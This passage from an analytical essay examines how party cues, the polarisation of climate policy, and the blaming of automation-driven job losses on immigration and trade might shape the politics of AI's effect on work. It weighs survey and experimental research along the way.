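Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by their answers, but a call-centre worker who is about to lose 15,000 a year has a reason to want compensation whichever party supports it. Macy and colleagues also deliberately chose statements about which people had little existing opinion, where chance has the most influence.

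The experiments also left out politicians, news coverage and advertising, and participants could not talk to one another. These omissions probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one. Macy and colleagues think a chat room would have produced much stronger pressure to conform.

The early leads lasted partly because participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a lead of one looked the same as a landslide. In an earlier experiment with song downloads, people saw running totals, and a later reanalysis found that the separate groups of participants were drifting back towards the result reached without social influence. Macy and colleagues defend showing only the leader on the grounds that people in real life usually know only which party backs something. That seems right, but some of the persistence still came from the design.

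Real early movers aren't chosen at random. A governor or a union leader has donors, members and a record to consider. AI proposals that resemble old political disputes, such as taxing owners to pay workers, probably start with a partisan lean too strong for any ten people to reverse. Luck should matter more for questions with no obvious parallel in past disputes, such as who is liable when an AI lawyer gives bad advice.

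Studies closer to real politics differ on how strong party cues are. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on a hypothetical American free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favoured it. But Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that the cues people meet in actual news coverage barely change most people's policy views. This may be because everyday news mostly covers issues on which people already know where the parties stand, so another reminder adds little. If so, cues would have most of their effect when an issue is new, as AI policy roughly is now.

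### How climate divided the parties

Climate change is the best-documented case of a technical subject going through all of these stages. By Guber's account, the US Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970 with no votes against, and only one House member declined to support them. Congress expanded the act in 1990, with 89 senators in favor and a House vote of 401 to 25. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was one of the bill's House cosponsors. In February 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he brought a snowball into the Senate chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

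The early agreement had been broad but rather shallow. Guber recalls that the sociologist Riley Dunlap and a colleague warned in 1974 that business would resist once the costs of environmental protection became clear. The clearest break came with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. During the negotiations, conservatives attacked both the treaty's economics and the science behind it.

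Voters divided over climate change more slowly than politicians did. *Unbalanced*, an essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula for the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, reports that Republican and Democratic voters differed little in their beliefs about climate change before Kyoto. By 2000 Gallup found a 14-point gap between the parties in the share who worried a great deal about it, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points. In Guber's figures for 2015, 89 per cent of Democrats expected global warming to happen within their lifetime, against 37 per cent of Republicans. The scientific consensus grew stronger over the same years.

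### What drove them apart

The best-known explanation is an organized effort to spread doubt. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that conservative think tanks, industry groups and a few contrarian scientists misled the public, with unwitting help from journalists who gave both sides equal space. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021), a research review, also points to the fossil fuel industry's funding of politicians who oppose climate policy.

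Merkley and Stecula doubt that the campaign reached many voters directly. They counted who appeared in climate coverage, including that of Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and found deniers in no more than 25 per cent of articles between 1984 and 2014. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45 per cent of coverage during the Kyoto debate to about 10 per cent by 2014, while the party gap kept growing. This is decent evidence that newspapers were not the main channel, but weaker evidence about the campaign as a whole, because a think tank can persuade a senator without appearing in the news. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican office-holders. Guber notes that by 2016, 182 members of Congress, all Republicans, had denied global warming or questioned its human causes.

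Others put more weight on the proposed remedies. Most plans to cut emissions involve taxes or regulation, which conservatives disliked long before anyone proposed them as climate policy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay use the term "solution aversion" for doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. In their 2014 experiments, Republicans accepted climate science more readily after reading about a free-market remedy than after reading about regulation.

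Yet conservatives in other rich countries dislike taxes too, and Guber notes that the Republican Party's rejection of climate science can look anomalous compared with conservative parties abroad. Who proposes a remedy also matters a good deal. Van Boven and Sherman describe experiments on two kinds of climate policy, one that progressives have historically preferred and one designed to suit conservatives, a carbon tax that doesn't increase the size of government. Republicans and Democrats were both more supportive of either kind when politicians from their own party had proposed it.

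One of these experiments used a real carbon tax proposal on Washington State's 2016 ballot. Because the proposal had prominent supporters and opponents in both parties, the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by Democrats and opposed by Republicans, or the reverse. Democratic and Republican respondents were further apart when they saw the first version. Democrats still liked the tax more than Republicans did when they saw the reverse, so the proposal's content also affected opinions.

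*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that Republican scepticism about climate change tracked messages from Democratic leaders. In the paper's experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views. Merkley and Stecula attribute this to a backlash against Democratic messages.

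According to their essay, more than half of climate stories at times mentioned Democratic leaders, who since the 1990s had supported climate science or climate policy in at least 90 per cent of their messages. Republican messages were rarer and vaguer, and under 20 per cent of them cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency. Former vice president Al Gore, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007. Three-quarters of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him.

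Democratic leaders talk most about climate when a bill or treaty is at stake, which is also when opponents have most reason to spend money and make speeches. This makes the two influences hard to separate in polling over time. The experiment avoids this problem, but it measures only how one message affects an answer given shortly afterwards. By Obama's second term, over 40 per cent of Republican messages openly opposed climate science or climate policy, so Republicans also had plenty of cues from their own side.

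Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science therefore can't fully explain their climate doubts, which they seem to have picked up from politics.

These explanations are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Industry money and dislike of regulation explain why Republican politicians turned against climate policy, and make it unlikely that the parties could have swapped sides as they did in the parallel worlds. Cues explain how the division spread to voters who had not followed the policy debate.

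Politicians can also raise or lower the level of conflict. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from four swing states, covering 2013 to early 2017. Polarization in these debates rose and fell. It rose around domestic political events, where there was an opponent to blame, while storms and international climate summits made little difference. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that politicians amplify disagreement when it helps them mobilize supporters. The study covers only four years under one president, but divisions that people express in response to political cues may be easier to reverse than a change in their values.

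### Agreement that neither side sees

Republican voters were less hostile to climate action than their representatives. In large surveys from 2014 and 2016, Van Boven and Sherman report, most Republicans agreed that climate change was happening, that people were causing it and that cutting emissions would help. (Gallup's 37 per cent is lower partly because its question was about warming within the respondent's lifetime.)

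Both sides underestimated this agreement. In the cue experiments, participants also guessed how the average Democrat and the average Republican would respond to the same policy. They overestimated Republicans' opposition to Democratic proposals and Democrats' opposition to Republican ones. These guesses predicted people's own support, and once Van Boven and Sherman controlled for them, the politicians' positions had no significant additional effect. This suggests that cues influence people largely by signaling what others like them think. The evidence is correlational, so people may instead be projecting their own opinions onto their party.

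A mistaken party cue can sustain itself. A Republican who likes a carbon tax but believes other Republicans hate it has reason to keep quiet, so other Republicans hear less support for it. Being better informed does not protect people from party cues, since those who knew more about climate policy were more influenced by them.

### Where AI resembles climate and where it differs

AI's effect on work is also technical, slow to show up in statistics and hard for most people to judge for themselves, so it is attractive to rely on party cues. Many remedies involve taxes or regulation, and a wealthy industry has already spent heavily on elections. Van Boven and Sherman describe a study of the Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs policies whose components had support in both parties in 2018. Republican opposition grew, most of all among Fox News viewers, as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez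 and other prominent Democrats spoke up for it. Some of the same politicians are now active on AI, including Ocasio-Cortez, who is a sponsor of the proposed moratorium on data centres.

The parties' views of AI companies have diverged since 2024, which The Washington Times (2026) connects with an administration that favours deregulation and rapid AI expansion. The 12-point gap over OpenAI's reputation is close to the 14-point gap over worry about climate change in 2000. The climate gap was once small, but the questions differ too much for this comparison to be a forecast.

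AI was at first a less divisive issue in American state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support across parties, even for regulation. Neither party was identified with the issue, the industries that AI was disrupting weren't all aligned with one party, and legislators deferred to academics whom both parties trusted.

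Sponsors could also place a bill in a policy field where the parties weren't already fighting, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, an AI bill about insurance pricing causes less partisan conflict than one about policing. These opportunities shrank as AI became tied to fields identified with one party, as lobbying became better coordinated and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

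Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted replied, and they studied only bills that passed, which were presumably less divisive. Still, their argument is directly relevant to jobs, because there are few less contested policy areas into which a plan for displaced workers could be moved. Compensation belongs to tax and welfare policy, and deciding who gets the remaining jobs soon brings in immigration.

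Climate policy threatened jobs concentrated in coal, oil and gas regions that came to vote mostly Republican, whereas AI affects office workers, writers and managers as well as call-centre staff. The Axios poll found that many voters in both parties expected AI to harm their own careers and wages. A Republican leader who dismissed the problem would be ignoring a worry shared by about a third of the party's voters, who may trust their own payslips over what the leader says. The AI industry has also backed candidates of both parties so far.

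AI also lacks anything like the scientific consensus on warming. Economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has cost, so a voter who doubts the losses isn't denying settled science. But nobody can appeal to an agreed estimate when politicians exaggerate in either direction.

### The case for party conflict

All of this assumes that it is bad for an issue to become partisan. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought an issue with no party conflict was the greater danger. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join in. The losing side in a private conflict therefore needs to draw in more people, while the winning side wants to keep them out. Political parties are the main way people without money or connections can draw others in.

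In the call-centre region, each of the 20 owners knows exactly what is at stake. Each of the million customers saves only the price of a lunch and will never attend a hearing about it. The 2,000 workers each stand to lose 15,000 a year and have no lawyers. If both parties agree that AI is good for growth, the important decisions move to tax offices and planning committees, where the owners are well represented. Once one party campaigns for full compensation, the other has to explain why it disagrees, and a voter with ten minutes to spare can pick a side. Without that dispute, the workers lose the income and no one votes on whether to compensate them.

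The evidence partly supports him. Chueri and Törnberg found that members of parliament seldom propose compensation for people who lose out from AI, which may reflect the absence of party conflict. Leifeld and Fisher found that polarization in the climate debate went together with wider participation. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed on a party-line vote after years of failed attempts at a bipartisan deal. But Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in 2025, once they had the votes.

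Schattschneider's argument depends on voters comparing what the parties offer. If voters mostly adopt whatever position their party takes, the politicians and donors who moved first have already made the choice. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, 2013) tested how polarization affects this comparison. Americans received strong and weak arguments about oil and gas drilling and about the DREAM Act, a plan to give legal status to some young immigrants. Some also learned which side each party supported, and whether the parties were close together or far apart.

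When the parties were close together, people moved towards the side with the stronger argument, even if they knew which party supported it. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even when its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed.

In the survey experiments by Druckman and his colleagues, people paid less attention to arguments when the parties were far apart, while party labels alone did little damage. Parties in a region could therefore compete as Schattschneider wanted, with one proposing full compensation and the other half, and voters could still notice which had the better case. That becomes much harder if each party treats the other's plan as a threat to the country. Skytte's results suggest that cues in ordinary news are weaker, so the loss of attention is probably smaller outside the experiments. Some countries have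 kept parts of climate policy out of party competition through citizens' assemblies and negotiated settlements for coal regions, though Schattschneider would have asked who was included.

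## How job losses from machines get blamed on immigration and trade

Party conflict helps displaced workers only if the parties argue about what caused their job losses. In the call-centre region, each worker may lose 16,000 a year, 15,000 of it because of software and 1,000 because of immigration. A party might well win by promising to stop all immigration, even though that would recover only a sixteenth of the loss.

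Blame misattribution means blaming one cause, such as immigration, for job losses that come mainly from another, such as machines. This happens partly because job losses from machines are hard to see. A company that moves a plant abroad leaves an empty building, but a company that automates may keep the building and stop replacing workers who leave. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, suggests that this helps explain why journalists cover offshoring more than automation. Job losses from AI are even harder to see, because employers have mostly hired fewer young people and dismissed few workers.

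People also like technology. In a 2011 survey that Wu cites, only 6.9 per cent of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing it would be a bad thing. But Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most Americans and Germans see digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, though only a quarter worry about their own prospects. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, cite a poll in which 85 per cent of Americans wanted to restrict machines to hazardous jobs.

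Foreigners are easier to blame for job losses than machines are. Wu argues that people tend to treat an outsider's gain as their own loss, and that having someone to blame restores a sense of control. Politicians can then offer a simple remedy, such as a tariff, a wall or a visa limit, but they have no equivalent for jobs lost to software. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted Donald Trump's tweets up to April 2020 and found that 29 used the words "automation", "robot" or "technology", while at least 528 used "trade" or "tariff". Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate in 2016 who acknowledged the problem, according to Wu, and her campaign website mentioned it six times.

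### Workers at risk in the 2016 election survey

Wu tested the idea with the 2016 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Respondents named the country's most important problem in their own words, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

The survey also asked people to describe their jobs. Wu matched the descriptions to detailed occupations and scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for how likely computers were to take it over. She then compared workers in jobs at higher and lower risk of automation, adjusting for education, income, age, gender, party, nationalism and ethnocentrism, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own ethnic group than towards others. She also adjusted for import competition in each worker's industry and the foreign-born population of the congressional district.

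Workers at higher risk from automation were more hostile to immigration and free trade agreements. Going from a risk score of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.6 on immigration and 1.4 on trade. If half the workers in the safest jobs wanted fewer immigrants, about 61 per cent of those in the riskiest jobs would. A more realistic comparison, between jobs scored 0.3 and 0.7, gives a gap of about 5 points. The full range from 0 to 1 mattered about as much as one and a half steps on the survey's scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican.

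Wu found no clear link with views on offshoring, perhaps because 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it. Workers who still had jobs that had been heavily automated in the past were friendlier to free trade than others. But among people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, those from heavily automated occupations were more hostile to both trade and immigration.

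These workers might face foreign competition as well as machines and be reacting to it sensibly. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people whose work faces little competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant staff, and the link held. This is good evidence against that explanation for trade, but weaker evidence against it for immigration. Restaurants can't import their waiters' work from abroad, but they can hire recent immigrants, so restaurant staff may face more competition from immigrants than factory workers do.

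The survey never asked respondents what had caused their troubles, so the misattribution in the title is Wu's inference. The risk scores also predate modern AI and rate creative work as fairly safe, so the same pattern may not hold for copywriters and junior programmers.

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies, with 31,581 participants in all, that measured worry about automation directly. In the seven that used existing American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who thought automation harmed workers tended to view immigrants more negatively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that this link remained after adjusting for political ideology and for other worries about work, including offshoring.

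In the last of the 12 studies, participants decided which workers a company should lay off to cut costs. Those who read that the company was adopting technology to do human work laid off a larger percentage of the immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring. Participants had no reason to think that immigrants had caused the layoffs. They seem to have protected the people they saw as their own once jobs became scarce, which they could do without mistaking the cause.

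### Telling people about the machines

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told Americans about the threat of automation and then asked for their policy views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their opinions on immigration and trade even after reading that automation was the greater risk to jobs, and that their support for retraining did not increase. In the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang says that raising awareness "did not decrease opposition to globalization". She suspects that feeling threatened by foreigners matters more than economic anxiety.

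Zhang and Anil Menon have since run a similar study on AI, in which they gave people forecasts of "transformative AI" arriving as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the early dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

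A null result on average can hide groups that react differently. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) found experimentally that cues about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter immigration limits and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Respondents in general remained reluctant to restrict the technology. This fits what the climate research showed about party cues, since people may be worried by machines but learn from their party whether to blame immigration or trade.

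*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) provides the best evidence that a correction can work, but that evidence is fragile. In a survey experiment, 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. One version gave no cause, and the others attributed the layoffs to machines. Attributing them to machines did not change average support for retraining, taxes on firms, tariffs or immigration limits. It did raise the share of people who said firms are justified in automating by 4.2 percentage points, from a base of 35.7%.

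Ladreit then compared respondents who said they had once lost a job to a robot with other respondents. When the article gave no cause, the first group favoured immigration limits more, by 0.42 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). When the article named machines as the cause, the gap was 0.16 and no longer statistically significant. Ladreit concludes that misperceptions partly drive anti-immigrant feeling after automation.

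But the drop from 0.42 to 0.16 is uncertain. Based on the published statistics, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Counting both groups that read about machines, including one that also read about how effective the government is, lowers that chance to about one in sixteen. The design is also puzzling, because people who say a robot took their job already know what happened to them, so they can hardly be blaming immigrants for it by mistake. At most, they guessed wrongly about the company in the article.

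However, *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, in which thinking about robot workers made people more tolerant of other races, religions and nationalities. In one study, 323 participants read either that robots were here to stay or that they were a fad, and those who read that robots were here to stay were willing to live next to slightly more kinds of people. The proposed explanation is that humans seem more alike when compared with robots.

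The effects were small, and that study had no neutral comparison group, although a later one did. The conflict with Gamez-Djokic and Waytz may come from what each team prompted people to think about. People who think of robots as strange beings may feel closer to other humans, while people who think about how many jobs are left may feel differently. A worker in the call-centre region is more likely to be thinking about jobs.

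Experiments also disagree on whether fear of machines increases support for state intervention. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a reposted column by the researchers, describes an experiment in which that fear raised workers' demand for taxation and redistribution. The workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy. Fear of machines therefore need not lead to hostility towards foreigners, though it sometimes does.

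### Changing the reason for a layoff

Experiments that vary the cause of a job loss have produced clearer results. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, surveyed 5,685 Americans in 2018. Most read a news story about a garment plant whose closure put 900 jobs at risk. The stories differed only in the reason for the closure. A comparison group read about the same plant with no closure. Respondents then chose whether the government should do nothing, give workers financial help or restrict imports. The table shows the percentage who chose to restrict imports, adjusted for differences between the groups.

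| Reason for the closure | All | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Bad management | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| New technology | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Falling demand | 15 | 9 | 29 |
| Work moves to France | 23 | 14 | 45 |
| Work moves to Cambodia | 29 | 16 | 56 |

The rise from 9 to 14 per cent in the share choosing import limits is the nearest result here to blaming foreigners for job losses caused by machines. These respondents knew that technology had closed the plant, and import limits would do little about that. The increase is only 5 people in 100, and hardly any of them were Clinton supporters. Wu found that Democrats did turn to tariffs, but Di Tella and Rodrik allowed only one answer, so they would have missed Democrats whose second choice was a tariff.

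Most respondents adjusted the remedy to the cause. They were about twice as likely to want import limits when the work went to Cambodia as when a machine did it. Naming Cambodia instead of France raised support for those limits by six points, even though the workers lost the same amount. Financial help was the most popular response, at about 70 per cent in the comparison group, but stories about trade made it less popular. So when a politician names a foreign country, some of the added support for a tariff comes from people who would otherwise have favoured paying the workers.

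Chaudoin and Mangini think voters may understand what they are doing when they favor tariffs over restrictions on robots. By their account, many people are economic nationalists who want their country to make things for itself. These people have mixed feelings about restricting American robots, which eliminate American jobs but keep production and technology at home. They have no such doubts about tariffs, because imports eliminate jobs and also make the country dependent on foreigners.

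An experiment with 3,154 Americans in autumn 2020 used an invented article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the work went to American workers, foreign workers, American technology or foreign technology. Respondents rated tariffs, limits on automation and higher unemployment benefits from 0 to 100. When foreign workers were the cause, people put more weight on tariffs and less on benefits. When American technology was the cause, benefits carried the most weight and limits on automation the least. When the technology was foreign, people shifted back from benefits towards regulation.

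Ignorance can't easily explain that last result, because a worker loses as much to a foreign robot as to an American one. The theory also fits American politics in 2026, when President Trump resists slowing AI for fear that China would gain. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that nationalists would turn against automation if much of it came from abroad. Still, only 63 per cent of their respondents could identify the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey, minutes after reading about it. Some had read carelessly, as voters do when they follow the news.

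### Is it really a mistake?

Workers misattribute blame only if they wrongly believe that immigration or trade, rather than machines, caused job losses and support restrictions because of that belief. There is less evidence for each point than popular accounts suggest.

Imports did eliminate many jobs. Di Tella and Rodrik cite an estimate that competition from China accounted for 10 per cent of the manufacturing jobs the United States lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20 per cent with indirect effects. Manufacturing lost almost six million jobs in that decade, so the estimate implies roughly 600,000 to a little over a million jobs. Machines and shifts in demand eliminated more jobs nationally, but a furniture worker whose factory closed when Chinese imports arrived is right to blame trade. Wu notes research suggesting that export growth roughly offset these losses, but new export jobs don't help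 workers in towns that didn't get them.

Many workers also blame machines. In another poll that Frey and colleagues cite, more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a prime reason for being out of work. Automation and trade also overlap as causes of job loss, since better software makes it easier to send work abroad.

The case that people are mistaken is stronger for immigration in one respect, because most of the research Wu reviews finds that it has little effect on native workers' pay. But people want less immigration for reasons unrelated to wages, including housing, public spending, respect for the law and a wish to keep the country culturally familiar. Some of these reasons are better than others, and none depends on believing that an immigrant took somebody's job, so no fact about robots would refute them. Zhang's participants may have accepted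 what they read about automation and seen no reason to change their views on immigration.

The phrase therefore describes public debate better than it describes voters. Politicians and journalists gave trade and immigration far more attention than their share of the job losses justified, and Trump's tweets are a fair measure of that. Whether individual workers were confused remains uncertain. Fact sheets might help confused voters, but voters with a settled preference need someone to argue with them about it.

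A better safety net would reduce the need to settle what caused job losses. Chaudoin and Mangini point out that such help works whatever the cause, so it is odd that politicians argue so much about whether to blame trade or automation. By contrast, a tariff or a visa limit helps only if trade or immigration caused the loss.

### Robots, imports and votes

Surveys find small or uneven effects of automation on opinion, but studies of places and elections find larger effects on votes. Frey and colleagues found that exposure to robots raised support for Trump in 2016, and Wu cites their study as evidence that robots swung the election. She also cites work on 11 West European countries that links the threat of automation to support for the radical right. Ladreit notes that one European study also found smaller gains for the radical left. Jane Gingrich found that automation raised support for mainstream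 parties.

Imports have had similar effects. Chaudoin and Mangini review studies in which areas hit by foreign competition turned against incumbents or towards protectionist and right-wing candidates. One study instead found that Democrats gained in the US House and then backed more redistribution.

Robots and imports affect voter turnout differently. *Robots, China and Polls* (Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues, 2021) compared American counties between 2000 and 2016. One more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered turnout by 0.64 percentage points, or 640 people in a county with 100,000 eligible voters. Chinese imports had no such negative effect. Perhaps people who lose out to machines stay at home because they see nothing on the ballot about it, whereas people who lose out to imports have someone to vote against. The county data can't confirm this, because they don't show individual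 voters' motives. If it is right, not discussing job losses from machines does harm even where nobody blames foreigners, because the people who lose out take less part in deciding what to do about it.

These election studies can be consistent with Zhang's null results, because participants in an online survey spend a minute reading a paragraph from a stranger, while people in a factory town hear the same explanation from candidates, neighbours and television for years.

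### Vance, Karp and the H-1B visa

Vice President JD Vance has argued that fear of losing jobs to AI distracts from trade and immigration. At a technology forum in Washington in July 2025, he said that if robots were taking everyone's jobs, productivity would be soaring, and it wasn't. He then attacked Microsoft for laying off 9,000 workers while applying for visas for foreign workers. Microsoft replied that the applications were unrelated to the layoffs and that most were extensions for existing staff.

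Vance's point about productivity was a reasonable reply to claims of mass displacement, which American payroll data still don't show. It is less relevant to the young people whom employers never hired, and it gives no reason to think that foreigners are why they weren't hired.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers include the US immigration authorities. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would destroy many office jobs but leave plenty of work for citizens, especially those with vocational training. He therefore found it hard to see why a country would want large-scale immigration, except for people with very specialised skills.

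Vance doubts that AI is taking jobs and Karp is sure that it will, yet both favour less immigration. Neither man is a typical voter, but they illustrate how a view on immigration can stay the same whatever researchers find about machines. Karp correctly attributes machine job losses to machines, but the workers AI displaces may not be suited to the jobs immigrants would otherwise fill. In the call-centre region, his argument works only if the 2,000 workers are willing and able to do care work, and some may be neither.

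The sharpest American dispute is over the H-1B, a temporary visa for foreign professionals that technology companies use heavily. Republicans split over it in December 2024, when Elon Musk defended the programme against nationalists such as Steve Bannon. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications from abroad, initially for a year. His proclamation cited high unemployment among recent computer science graduates.

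Foreign competition is real in computing, where most H-1B holders work and which is one of the fields most exposed to AI. But new visas can't by themselves explain the sudden fall in young workers' employment that began after late 2022, because the annual limit on new visas for companies has been 85,000 since the mid-2000s. A steady inflow can still make the drop worse, since the same number of newcomers compete for fewer openings, so a graduate has some reason to resent both AI and the visa program.

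On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders argued in January 2025 that companies use the H-1B mainly to replace well-paid Americans with cheaper workers who can't easily leave. He also wants to tax AI companies' stock. In both cases he blames the employer, who chooses between citizens, visa holders and machines according to cost. This avoids blaming migrants themselves and makes it less urgent to work out which cause did the most damage. But it still leads to restricting their visas, and an engineer in Bangalore who loses a job offer may not care that Sanders blames the employer.

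### Where workers are scarce

In Japan the argument is almost reversed. The working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, and employers in care, construction and farming can't fill their vacancies, so a machine that does this work doesn't displace anyone. Politicians have long promoted robots as a way to need fewer foreign workers, which is similar to Karp's reasoning.

Robots have not ended Japan's labor shortage. In 2019 the government created a visa for workers in sectors with shortages, and in 2024 it raised the visa's ceiling to 820,000 people over five years. Immigration still became a fierce political issue. Sanseito, a party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house election of July 2025. Because Japan was short of workers, this suggests that hostility to immigration does not depend on blaming foreigners for unemployment. Japanese voters had other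 grievances, including prices and mass tourism.

People seem to worry less about machines when labour is scarce. In *Little to Lose*, Wu and Sun (2025) link Chinese factory workers' attitudes toward automation to the other work they could take. A worker who can easily find an equally good job loses little when a robot arrives, but the call-centre workers lose 15,000 because they can't.

### Anger at AI companies

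The American public of 2026 looks different from the one Wu studied. Three answers in 3,650 is less than 0.1 per cent, whereas one Republican pollster found that one per cent of voters in the 2026 midterms voted on the basis of AI. The questions differ, and one per cent is still tiny, but most Americans now think that AI companies are trying to replace workers.

Several of the conditions for shifting blame from machines to immigration and trade are weaker with AI. Data centres are large and easy to see. AI companies have famous owners whom voters can dislike, and a town can vote down a data centre, as many did in November. Technology is also less popular than it was.

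The change is uneven. Republicans still view AI and companies such as OpenAI more favorably than Democrats do, and radical-right parties in other countries' parliaments mostly discuss AI as an opportunity. Job losses from machines can therefore be blamed on immigration and trade more easily on the right, where people who like the companies also tend to distrust immigration, as the economic nationalists did in Chaudoin and Mangini's theory.

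Anger at companies can also merge with anger at foreigners. Vance accused Microsoft of betraying Americans and cited its visa holders as proof. A voter who despises technology billionaires can find that argument persuasive without blaming immigrants for automation.

Even when voters blame machines for job losses, they may choose a remedy that doesn't help the workers affected. If the region refuses planning permission for a data centre, the call centres can run the same software from servers in the next state, and each worker is still 15,000 a year worse off.

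## How taboos keep options out of debate, and what they protect

People in a region may correctly identify why jobs were lost and still never discuss some of the remedies. The two silent councillors in the call-centre region, one wanting fewer foreign workers and the other opposed to paying displaced workers anything, may fear their colleagues' reaction. If they do speak, their colleagues may refuse to compare the proposal with others. Or the people who run the council's agenda may never schedule it. The minutes look the same in all three cases, but a secret ballot, for example, helps only when the obstacle is fear.

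### Keeping quiet

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, founder of the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, described a "spiral of silence" in the 1970s. She argued that people fear isolation and so keep estimating which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their own opinion is losing ground speak up less. Others then hear that opinion less often and conclude that it is rarer than it is, so more of its holders fall silent.

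A loud minority can lead people to censor themselves. Middle Tennessee State University's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* describes how a speaker meets fierce criticism, loses friends or has relatives refuse to come to Thanksgiving dinner, and decides that speaking isn't worth it. The average effect seems modest, though. Jörg Matthes and his colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to voice it.

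Some people go further and say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misstating one's views in public under social pressure. A councillor who votes against a limit on foreign workers that he secretly favours misleads his colleagues more than one who stays at home, since they count him as an opponent. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites research in which American college graduates expressed less support for immigration restrictions when researchers asked them directly than when a subtler method let them hide their answers. People can also misjudge what others think, as in 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

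Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how little the public record may reveal about private opinion. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 residents come to a meeting and all of them privately want the two-year limit. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak regardless, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first resident speaks, which prompts the second, and those two prompt the third, until all 100 have spoken.

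If the resident with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first resident speaks and everyone else stays silent, because no one else is willing to speak after only one person has. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but it cuts the number of speakers from 100 to 1, and a reporter in the hall would describe that speaker as a lone crank.

People don't follow their thresholds this strictly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes such cascades less sensitive to one person's threshold. In the meeting example, if each of the 99 silent residents has a 1 per cent chance of speaking anyway, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, which is enough to set off all the rest. Over three meetings the chance is about 95 per cent. Silence that depends on one missing speaker probably doesn't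 last long, so a taboo that survives for years must depend on something more durable, such as many people with high thresholds or real penalties for speaking.

### Who holds back, and about what

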